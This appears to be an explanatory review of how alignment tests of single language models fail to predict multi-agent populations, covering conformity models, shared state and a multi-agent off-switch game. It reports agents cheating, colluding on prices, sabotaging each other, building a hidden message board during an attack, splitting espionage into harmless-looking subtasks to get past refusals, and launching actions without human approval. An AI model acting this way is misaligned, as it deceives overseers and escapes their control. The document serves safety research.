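# Alignment evaluation of multi-agent language model deployments: from single models to populations

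## Single models, teams and populations: what an alignment test examines

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to the values and preferences of the people it acts for. An alignment evaluation tests how far a system does so. Testers put a model into situations in which it could lie, break a rule or do harm, and count how often it does. Most of today's tests concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer text with text, and most of these tests examine one model at a time. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), developers currently check traits such as honesty and the refusal of harmful requests in a single agent that deals with a single user.

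Companies now run many copies of a model side by side and let them read one another's messages, edit the same files or trade on the same market. So far, some of these groups have behaved as single-model tests of their members would suggest and others have not. The tests alone do not show which groups will behave as expected.

### What a single-model test measures

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) is a typical recent test of agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action rather than fail at its goal. It has 35 scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat. In each, the model plays an office worker with an inbox, some simulated tools and two or three very easy tasks. While doing the tasks, it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity for misconduct, such as a chance to mislead its operators. The scenario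 never points out either one, which makes it harder for the model to detect the test. A second model, GPT-5 mini, then grades the transcript against a rubric.

The testers ran each scenario 25 times, for 875 trials per model. A model's score is the share of its trials that the judge marked as misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored near zero. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored worst, and the ten models' scores spanned 62 percentage points.

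Each trial starts with no record of earlier ones, so ordinary binomial statistics apply. If the true rate of bad behaviour is p, the standard error of an estimate from n trials is √(p(1−p)/n), which is at most 10 percentage points for the 25 trials of one scenario and at most 1.7 for all 875. A model with no bad trials in 25 could still have a true rate as high as about 11% in that scenario (the 95% upper bound). With no bad trials in 875, the bound on its average rate drops to about 0.3%. These results are good evidence only of how often this model, with these prompts and tools, misbehaves in 35 situations that the testers picked, as judged by GPT-5 mini.

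The rate at which a single agent misbehaves in tests can be used to forecast misbehavior in a group, provided that the members cannot see one another. If an agent cheats in 1% of trials, 100 such agents working in isolation on one trial each will cheat once on average, and the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This calculation no longer holds if the agents can read one another's work, because the hundredth agent then faces a situation that depends on what the other 99 have done and that no tester wrote.

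Testing a model alone can fail to predict how a population of models will behave. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied populations of language-model monitors that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. They added a minority of agents that always argued for one decision. Alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically then led to sharply different group outcomes. A tester could correct a single-model score that was too optimistic by a fixed amount, but no correction to the score can separate two alerts that score nearly the same. These populations were under deliberate pressure, and a population without planted agents may track its members more closely. Testing a team on one task is not enough either, because according to *Aligning AI Teams*, a narrow gap between team and single agent on one task does not guarantee that the team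 will be aligned on others.

### Agents, shared state and runs

In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and the ability to act. It reads its situation, takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes well-equipped agents with persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, a file system and a command line. Twenty researchers interacted with these agents for two weeks.

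Memory is whatever an agent carries from one step to the next, and experiments differ widely in how much they allow. Shared state is anything that several agents read and change, such as a message board, a codebase, a market or a fish stock. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a simple example from a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, in which the file for each successful solution an agent submitted went into a library that all the others could read.

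A population is a set of agents whose actions can affect what the others see or can do. The 875 trials of AM-Bench are not a population, although they all use the same model. A hundred copies of a chatbot, each answering a different customer, are not a population either, but they become one if they write to a shared database.

A run is one complete history of a population. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used a very simple population of 50 agents, each holding one of two opinions. At every step, one agent, picked at random, receives the opinions of all the others and states which opinion it supports. The agents have no memory, so the past affects later steps only through the shared state, which here is the current list of opinions. The main example consists of 25 runs from each of seven starting splits of opinion.

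The sample size is the number of runs, because the agents within a run influence one another. If 50 agents in a run agree, their agreement counts as one observation. Those 25 runs take thousands of model calls but give only 25 observations of where the group ends up from a given start. Gathering evidence about a population therefore takes many more model calls than gathering evidence about a single model.

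### Four kinds of deployment

In the most controlled arrangement, an orchestrator splits a task into pieces, assigns them to subagents and assembles the results. A subagent may see only its own piece. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a prompt and return a result. People with bad intentions can use agents this way too. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude, Anthropic's model, break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude subagents then carried out. A subagent that reliably refuses harmful requests offers little protection if none of the requests it receives look harmful.

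Agents in a team with roles communicate more with one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set up a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns who email one another every turn, until a communication director writes the proposal for the client. In their software team, a project manager assigns tickets, and the coders share a codebase and approve one another's changes.

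Independent agents in a shared environment have no common task and may not know about one another. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to port the same Python program, each to a different language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction was harmless on its own. The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another.

In an open population, the agents belong to many owners and nobody is in charge of the whole. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets AI agents post and comment while humans only watch. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* puts its size at around 200,000 verified agents. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) forecasts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and transact with one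 another. The consultancy and the software team each have a single owner who could test the complete system before deploying it, but nobody can do that for Moltbook because nobody knows in advance which models will join or what instructions they will have.

### Four meanings of "misaligned"

Studies of these systems use the same word for different failures.

De Marzo and colleagues test a group of agents against its own preference, which they define as the opinion it settles on after starting evenly split. If the same group settles on the opposite opinion after a lopsided start, they call the outcome collective misalignment. With the model Gemma 3 27B, the group chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every start they tried, but on another pair of opinions, a strong enough initial majority made the group settle on the opinion it had not preferred.

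Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, compare the group with its members instead. They measure individual bias as the probability that an agent with an empty memory picks a given word, and collective bias as the share of runs in which the whole population agrees on that word. The two definitions sound alike but give different results in a common case. If members lean slightly towards a word and the population then agrees on it nearly every time, Flint and colleagues count this as a form of misalignment because the group has amplified a bias, while De Marzo and colleagues would see a group following its own preference. Neither definition requires the preferred option to be the better one.

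Whether agents broke an instruction is an easier standard to explain. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about one in seven cheated. This standard misses harms that nobody thought to forbid.

Shen and colleagues use an ethics score. A judge model rates each proposal on eight points that they adapted from Claude's constitution, the published principles on which Anthropic trains its models, and they compare the team's score with that of the same model working alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave single agents a mean of 0.85 and teams 0.42. Human raters, who scored a sample of 74 proposals, gave 0.72 and 0.38. But the comparison is relative, and a team that is exactly as bad as its members will pass it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no gap of this kind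 because both the teams and the single agents scored low. (OpenAI did not train GPT-4.1 on Claude's constitution, so the low scores do not show a failure by its developer's own lights.)

The last standard comes from game theory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses repeated games in which every player either cooperates or defects in each round, and places the group's welfare U on a scale between the worst and the best possible outcome:

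w = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

In the public goods game, w is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects. The right benchmark is less obvious in the collective risk dilemma, where the group needs m cooperators to secure a benefit for all. Any further cooperator gives something up without adding to that benefit, so a group in which everyone always cooperates scores lower than one with exactly m cooperators. The benchmark is even less settled for shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that most groups of language-model agents fail to preserve a renewable resource, but notes that this work left open which benchmark to measure the failure against.

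A welfare measure also has to specify whose welfare it counts. When Anthropic had agents play competing sellers, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Such an agreement benefits the sellers as a group but harms their buyers.

One of Flint and colleagues' experiments shows that a population can pass a test based on welfare and fail one based on preference. Two agents meet at random and each names one of two words. If the words match, both gain the same number of points, whichever word it is, and if not, both lose points. With the pair "straight" and "gay", a lone Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight", but populations of six or more swing towards "gay". Once everyone uses the same word, every meeting earns points, so the group reaches the highest welfare the game allows while using the word its members initially disfavoured. This reversal would matter little if the words were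 two file names, but it would matter more if they were "approve" and "deny". A claim that some percentage of populations is misaligned therefore means little unless it states the standard used, and percentages from studies with different standards should not be ranked together.

### Early statements of the problem

Critch and Krueger (2020) raised this worry before the experiments, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They sorted cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, from single/single (one person delegates to one system) to multi/multi. In their terms, the consultancy is single/multi and Moltbook is multi/multi. They observed that most technical safety work dealt with single/single delegation, and argued that a powerful system would not stay in that category for long, because its creators would have reason to sell copies, rival groups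 would have reason to replicate it, and outsiders would want a share of the control. They called this the multiplicity thesis.

Critch and Krueger considered arguments for and against the need to prepare for it in advance. An optimist can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists had found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms produced, gives grounds for pessimism. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which precedent would hold and recommended technical preparation as a precaution.

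In the same year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field to study situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The welfare standard fits within that programme.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues made the fullest statement of the problem in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They distinguish miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where nobody wants them to, as the price-fixing sellers did). Today's systems, they wrote, are "developed and tested in isolation". Their strongest claim is that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives can still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This claim is about what is possible, not how often it happens, and groups of advanced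 agents were still rare when they made it. They also foresaw that developers may have to test their agents together if those agents will interact once deployed, but that commercial secrecy gives developers a reason not to.

Experiments on populations of language-model agents followed mainly in 2025 and 2026, and they have become large. One experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used 9,167 agents to test whether a cheat would spread when a single cheater was planted in networks of 256. A case also occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

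## How shared state links one agent's choice to the next

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a message board that nobody had given them. Anderson, recounting a talk by OpenAI researchers, writes that an agent built the board out of file names inside a compromised package manager, a system for distributing software. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so.

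### The loop

Every population with a shared state goes through the same loop. Software describes the state to an agent, the agent acts, the action changes the state, and the next agent reads a description of the changed state. If S_t is the state at step t and it is agent i's turn, then:

o_t = O_i(S_t)

a_t ~ π_i(· | o_t)

S_{t+1} ~ T(S_t, a_t)

The observation function O_i turns the state into the text o_t that the agent reads. It is usually ordinary code that developers write early and rarely revisit. The policy π_i gives the probability of each possible action given that text, and it depends on the language model and its instructions. The sign ~ means the action is drawn at random, since a model can respond to the same text differently each time. The transition rule T produces the next state. On a message board, for example, the state is the list of posts, the observation function selects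 and orders the posts an agent sees, and the transition rule adds the new post to the list. An agent's private memory is part of the state that only that agent reads.

The important part of an agent's policy for collective behaviour is its response function, the probability that the agent takes an action given what it sees of the others' actions.

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same three functions to simulate how opinion develops on the Chinese social network Weibo. A second language model condenses the earlier posts into a short text, which every agent reads instead of all the posts, so a language model also performs part of the observation function.

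### Changing only the description of the state

Since the observation function is part of the loop, changing it could change what the population does even if the model and the environment stay the same. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested this with 17 agents at random positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read where the others stood relative to it and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to gather, and they had no memory. They all moved at once, according to

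x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + ω_i + K·f_i(t)

where x_i is the agent's position, ω_i is a small constant drift, f_i is its choice (+1, 0 or −1) and K sets how far a choice moves it.

The experimenters described the same positions in three ways. One description gave six summary numbers, which capture the broad shape of the distribution but not the detail. The other two listed the share of agents in each of 24 sectors of the circle, one labelling each sector by its midpoint and the other by its edges. The experimenters measured alignment by treating each position as an arrow from the centre of the circle and taking the length of the average arrow, which is 1 if all agents stand at one point and near 0 if they are evenly spread. They counted a run as synchronised if this length was at least 0.9 at the end. The table gives the number of synchronised runs out of six.

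| Model | K | Summary numbers | Sectors by midpoint | Sectors by edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.08 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

GPT populations synchronised only when they read the summary numbers, while Claude populations synchronised only when they read a list of sectors. When K was set to zero, so that choices had no effect, the runs were identical under all three descriptions. This rules out a difference in the simulation itself.

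The experimenters then froze 48 states from the GPT runs and showed each to GPT in all three forms. They compared the resulting action probabilities by total-variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. The average distance between two descriptions of the same state was 0.344, compared with 0.092 between repeated measurements of the same description. Even the two sector lists, which carry the same information, differed by 0.290. Claude and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed their answers when the description changed. In a further check on GPT, adding irrelevant text around the six summary numbers, without changing the numbers, moved the probabilities by 0.414, more than the average effect of switching descriptions.

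Populations of Claude agents that read summary numbers never synchronised in the main experiment, even though these agents tended to step towards a cluster of others when the experimenters showed them a single cluster. Their responses were also shifted by an angle of about 38 degrees, which may explain why they did not synchronise, but Ezaki and colleagues have not tested this.

The study used more than 500,000 model responses, but each condition had only six independent starting arrangements. The collective runs covered two models, one population size and one set of drifts. The summary numbers leave out information that the sector lists contain, so the conditions contrasted in the table differ in both information and presentation. Whether presentation alone can switch a population from one outcome to the other is still unknown. The agents had no goal, so synchronising did not count as success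 or failure.

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes an older experiment in which the agents did have a goal. In it, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a congested road network for 40 rounds. One version of the game has three routes, one of which is never worse for an individual driver, whatever the others do. If all 18 agents take that route, however, each has a cost of 360, compared with 300 if they split evenly between the other two. The experiment tested eight ways of describing the game's history to the agents. An average of 4.74 agents took the never-worse route when given a full transcript that included everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs. The average rose to 17.71 when each agent saw only a short list of its own choices and how much better it could have done each time. (Human players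 in an earlier study averaged 14.82.) The short list therefore brought the agents closest to the game-theoretic prediction, which is also the outcome with the higher cost for everyone. The descriptions differed in content as well as style, so the result is about what agents learn of the past and not only about formatting.

### Situations that testers choose and situations that populations produce

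The rate at which an agent misbehaves depends on the situations it meets. If d(o) is the share of time that it spends reading text o, its overall rate is

rate = Σ d(o) · π(misbehaves | o)

where the sum runs over all the texts it might read. In a single-model test, the testers choose d when they write the scenarios. In a population, nobody chooses d, because it results from the observation function, the policies of all the agents and the transition rule together. A test can therefore measure the policy perfectly in every scenario it includes and still give the wrong rate for the population, which may spend most of its time in situations outside the test. Changing one agent's instructions can change d for all the others.

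The effect of shared state also depends on which agents encounter it. Anderson points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been the easiest to persuade. A tester who showed the board to randomly chosen agents would measure an average response and could underestimate the board's effect.

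Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, distinguishes between predicting an agent's next choice from a recorded history and reproducing a whole group's behaviour when the predictor has to generate that history itself. Itkin fitted simple statistical models to 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 language-model agents updated their opinions over eight rounds. Giving the predictor the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of individual choices in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion on new questions in the pooled results, but the size of that improvement varied by setting.

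A standard identity, which Itkin applies to this case, shows where the group error comes from:

D = Σ_t E[ C_t + Σ_i e_it ]

D measures how far the predicted distribution of whole runs is from the true one. e_it is the error in predicting agent i at step t. C_t is the dependence between the agents' choices at step t, which is lost if the predictor treats each agent separately. The forecast error for any group quantity is then at most that quantity's range times √(D/2).

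Small errors add up quickly in this sum. With 32 agents and eight rounds, there are 256 predictions. If each has an error of only 0.001 and C_t is zero, D is 0.256, and the forecast share of agents who hold an opinion could be wrong by as much as 36 percentage points, though the real error may be much smaller. The formula gives some support to testing agents one at a time, but only if C_t is close to zero, because sufficiently accurate measurements of individual agents then guarantee a good group forecast. If choices at the same step depend on one another, D can be large even when every individual error is zero. The measurements must also cover the histories that the population produces, and collecting those requires running the population.

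Mi and colleagues had the same problem with data from people. They fine-tuned a model on individual Weibo posts as if the posts were independent, and the resulting simulation failed to follow the course of a real rumour.

### When individual results add up

A tester can predict how a population of agents will behave by adding up individual results if the agents do not affect one another, their errors are independent, and the total harm is the sum of the harm each agent causes.

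If agents do not affect one another, each faces the same situations as it would alone, so its rate of misaligned behavior in tests carries over to deployment, provided that the test scenarios resemble the real work. Interaction between agents changes those situations, so the true average rate may be higher than the tested one, or lower if, for example, agents catch one another's mistakes.

Errors are independent if one agent's failure gives no information about whether another will fail. Copies of one model can make related errors even if they never communicate, because they may all misread the same ambiguous instruction. A forecast that assumes independence will still be right about the average, since 100 agents that each fail 2% of the time produce two failures per run on average whether or not the failures are related. But it will be wrong about how often a run has no failures, or very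 many.

Harm is additive if the total harm is the sum of what each action would do on its own. When it isn't additive, we can infer little about the damage from even a perfect forecast of the number of violations. The subtasks that GTG-1002 handed to its Claude subagents each looked harmless, but together they made up an espionage campaign. The total harm can also be less than the sum. If 100 agents leak the same password, the last 99 leaks add little to the harm of the first.

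### An illustration: 100 agents and a 2% rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Two populations each have 100 agents. Each agent has one chance to break a rule and does so 2% of the time on average. In the first population, the agents act independently. In the second, they act in turn, and each one copies the record so far.

The copying follows a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with a weight of 0.02 for "violate" and 0.98 for "comply". Each agent picks an action with a probability proportional to its weight, and then adds a weight of 1 to the action it picked. After n agents, k of whom have violated the rule, the next one violates it with probability

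(0.02 + k) / (1 + n)

The first agent therefore violates the rule 2% of the time. If it does, the second agent's probability of violating the rule is 1.02/2, or 51%. If it complies, that probability is 0.02/2, or 1%. The second agent's average probability is 0.02 × 0.51 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2%, and every later agent's average is also 2%.

The chance of a run with no violations is 0.98^100, or about 13%, in the independent population. For the urn it is (0.98/1) × (1.98/2) × … × (99.98/100), or about 90%.

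| Per run of 100 agents | Independent | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Chance of no violation | 13% | 90% |
| Chance that a majority violates | about 10⁻⁵⁸ | 1.4% |
| Average number of violations, if there are any | 2.3 | 20 |

The correlation between two agents summarises how strongly their violations go together. If each violates the rule with probability p, it is

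ρ = (P(both violate) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation ρ between two agents' violations is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always do the same thing. In the urn, the chance that both violate is 0.02 × 0.51 = 0.0102, so ρ = (0.0102 − 0.0004) / 0.0196 = 0.5. Every pair of agents in the urn has this correlation, including the first and the hundredth. The correlation also explains the difference in spread, because the variance of the number of violations among n agents is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 50.5. The number of independent observations that a run is equivalent to is smaller by the same factor.

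A single-model test that starts each trial with an empty record would correctly measure a 2% violation rate for both populations, but it would not distinguish them. Even testing the copying population directly could mislead, because ten runs would all be free of violations about 35% of the time.

Which population is safer depends on how many violations it takes to cause harm. If one violation is enough for a disaster, the copying population is much safer, since 10% of its runs contain a violation, compared with 87% of the independent population's runs. Suppose instead that a harmful change to some software goes live only if two reviewers both approve it wrongly. Two independent reviewers with a 2% error rate would let it through 0.04% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it as in the urn, the rate rises to 1.02%, about 25 times as high.

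The urn model is convenient, but it doesn't describe how language models behave. The average stays at 2% because agents in the model copy compliance as readily as violations. If real agents copied violations more readily than compliance, the average would also rise.

A pattern like the urn's also does not prove that agents copied one another. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that the same predictions arise if a generator has a hidden tendency drawn from a beta distribution and each outcome depends on that tendency alone. The agents could therefore ignore one another and still produce the copying column of the table, if something they all share made them more prone to break the rule in some runs than in others. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a non-interacting baseline, in which the same number of agents do the same task without seeing one another's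 actions.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Whether a group of agents accepts human control can also depend on whether their payoffs are additive. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can form a group that is not. The proof extends the off-switch game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017.

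In the original game, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The agent does not know u, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting helps the agent because the human will usually stop a harmful action, but it has a cost because the human sometimes stops a good one. Agrawal and colleagues call the agent corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from acting or switching off. They show that this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An agent that is too confident about the value of its action, compared with its uncertainty, will not wait.

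An agent in a group is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. The group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait.

If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, u₁ + u₂, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. The second agent's action adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The same holds for any number of agents.

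The proof fails when the joint value is not the sum of the individual values. In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they split a budget, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent is corrigible on its own.

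When both agents are present, neither waits. If both waited, each would expect about 0.4, but the first agent could raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching. The only equilibrium is that both launch, with expected values of −0.10 for the first agent and 0.10 for the second. They launch because an agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

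The result does not depend on the small size of some of these margins, or on the value 0.48 being suspiciously close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues show that the single-agent condition has to hold for what an agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. For the first agent, this is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is only 0.16. Applying their condition to both agents shows that launching together is an equilibrium for any such pair of opposite beliefs between about 0.3 and 0.5.

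The proof concerns idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, not language models. It assumes that there is one human, that the agents' beliefs are fixed and known to each other, and that the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The result therefore shows that a group can lose corrigibility, but not how often this happens. Agrawal and colleagues write that they found the same failure with many other ways of combining values, but left those results to a longer version. If the agents knew all the values and the human never made mistakes, waiting would never be the worse choice.

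The definition of a corrigible group is also strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two nations' cyber-defence agents, which can each wait or act. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium and is better for both agents, but both acting is also an equilibrium. The group therefore counts as incorrigible, even though two agents that could talk to each other might well settle on waiting.

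Neither advertising agent sees the other's choice before making its own. Each is influenced only by what it expects the other to do, so hiding the agents' actions from one another would not solve this problem. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the value of acting together is close to the sum of the values of acting separately, which for the two campaigns could mean separate budgets. The two have to be very close, because even a small bonus for acting together can change what an agent does. An agent that expects its own action to earn 0.4 is corrigible alone, but with a bonus of 0.15 it will act without asking if it expects the other agent to act.

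## When agents follow the majority against their own preference

The urn example used an invented copying rate, but De Marzo and colleagues measured one in language-model agents. They recorded how an agent's choice between two opinions changes with the number of other agents on each side, and used the result to predict when a group can get stuck on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even start.

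### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

The experiment tested nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs are political, such as open or closed borders, and six are trivial, such as cats or dogs. The main runs used the population of 50 agents from the first section, in which one agent at a time reads a list of the others' opinions and picks a side.

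The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not include an agent's own previous opinion. The names on the list changed at every step, so no agent could build a reputation. In models that offer reasoning, the experimenters turned it off or set it to its minimum. An agent therefore had little information beyond two labels and the number of names beside each.

The design comes from an earlier, non-political study by the same group, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the options in that study were random letters, and that groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always ended up unanimous, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Replacing the letters with opinions gives the agents something to prefer, so their preferences can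 conflict with the majority's choice.

### The response curve

A single number describes the state of the group:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

N_A and N_B are the numbers of agents that hold opinions A and B, and N is the size of the group. If everyone holds A, m is 1. It is 0 for an even split and −1 if everyone holds B. For each model and pair of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues estimated the probability P(m) that an agent picks A, and fitted this curve:

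P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity: at β = 0 the agent picks either opinion with equal probability whatever the others do, and the larger β is, the more abruptly its choice switches as the majority changes. The parameter h measures bias. An agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when m = −h, so if h = 0.2, 60% of the group must hold B to cancel out the agent's preference for A.

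This formula is an agent's response function in this experiment. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

### When a contrary majority can last

Suppose that h is positive, so that the agents lean towards A. Each update replaces a random agent's opinion with a fresh draw from the curve. The group therefore drifts towards the value of m that its members' current answers would produce, which is 2P(m) − 1, and it stops drifting where

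m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This is a mean-field approximation because each agent responds to the group average. It suits an experiment in which every agent sees all the others, and it should become more accurate as groups grow. *Indirect tipping* (2026) supports this expectation in a different game, in which agents settle on conventions in pairs. There, the number of committed agents needed to change a convention approaches the mean-field value as the population grows.

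The solutions are the points where the curve tanh[β(m + h)] crosses the straight line m. The slope of the curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²). If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once, on the side that the agents prefer. If β is above 1 and h is small, they cross three times. The outer two crossings are stable states, one with most agents on A and one with most agents on B. The middle crossing is a tipping point, and a group drifts to A or B depending on which side of it the group starts.

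As h increases, the stable state at B and the tipping point move towards each other, until they meet and disappear. At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the line, so their slopes are equal:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −m_s, with m_s = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting this value of m into the equation for the stable states gives −artanh(m_s) = β(h − m_s), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Solving for h gives the boundary:

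h_c = m_s − artanh(m_s)/β

If β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c, a majority for B can sustain itself among agents that lean towards A. De Marzo and colleagues call this the metastable region.

### Two models that look the same in a balanced group

Suppose one model has β = 1.5 and h = 0.4, and another has β = 3 and h = 0.2. In a balanced group, m is 0, so the response depends only on the product βh. This product is 0.6 for both models, so both pick A 77% of the time.

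| | β = 1.5, h = 0.4 | β = 3, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A in a balanced group | 77% | 77% |
| Picks A when 80% of the group holds B | 35% | 8% |
| Boundary h_c | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Share of the group on A in each stable state | 98% | 99.9% or 0.9% |

When 80% of the group holds B and 20% holds A, agents running on the first model pick A 35% of the time, so A's share grows until nearly everyone holds A. Agents running on the second model pick A only 8% of the time, so A's share shrinks further. The second model's tipping point is about 65% of the group holding B, or 33 of 50 agents.

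A single-model test would not measure this 77% either. An agent in a balanced group reads a list of names with about half beside each opinion, while an isolated agent reads no list and may answer differently. De Marzo and colleagues describe their populations as individually aligned, but they estimated the bias h from agents that were reading about others. Even if the two numbers agreed, one number could not distinguish the models in the table, so a tester would have to measure the response at two or more splits of opinion.

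The theory assumes an infinitely large group, but in a finite group chance will eventually carry the agents back over the tipping point. How long this takes depends on how far below the boundary the pair lies. If every update is an independent draw from the curve, 50 agents of the second model that all start on B need about 6 billion updates on average to return to an even split. For a model with β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, h is also below the boundary of 0.14, but 50 agents would need only about 2,900 updates, or 57 each. Counting the pairs below the boundary can therefore overstate how many contrary majorities would last.

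The group must also first reach the side its agents don't prefer. If 50 agents of the second model start with opinions assigned by coin flips, about 4% of runs end up at B. If each agent instead starts with the answer it would give in a balanced group, 77% start on A, and the group almost never ends up at B unless outside influence moves it there or B previously had a large majority.

### How many opinion pairs are at risk

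More than 60% of opinion pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B conformed less and had fewer pairs in the region. De Marzo and colleagues could compare two model sizes in three families. In each family the larger model tended to have the higher β, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. They expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable.

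These percentages count the questions on which a group could get stuck, but give little indication of how often groups do. The runs from different starting splits fit the predicted boundary. For Gemma 3 27B, every starting split between renewable energy and fossil fuels led to renewables, and that pair is outside the region where a group can get stuck. The pair on which a majority held against the model's own preference is inside it.

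The percentages also depend on which questions the experimenters asked and how they worded them. Five versions of the prompt all gave S-shaped curves, but β and h varied enough between versions that some pairs could cross the boundary. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made little difference between 0.1 and 0.5. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed level or rose slightly with size and bias tended to fall, so larger groups may be somewhat easier to trap. Dolan reports that in the earlier study with random letters, conformity weakened as groups grew, until the largest groups could no longer agree. The two studies used different models and different kinds of options, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

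Misalignment here means only departure from the group's own default, so a group of agents that leans towards coffee is misaligned if it settles on tea. With this standard, nobody has to decide who is right about gun control. But the 60% figure is not a rate of harmful behaviour, because no agent had to refuse a dangerous request or act on its opinion.

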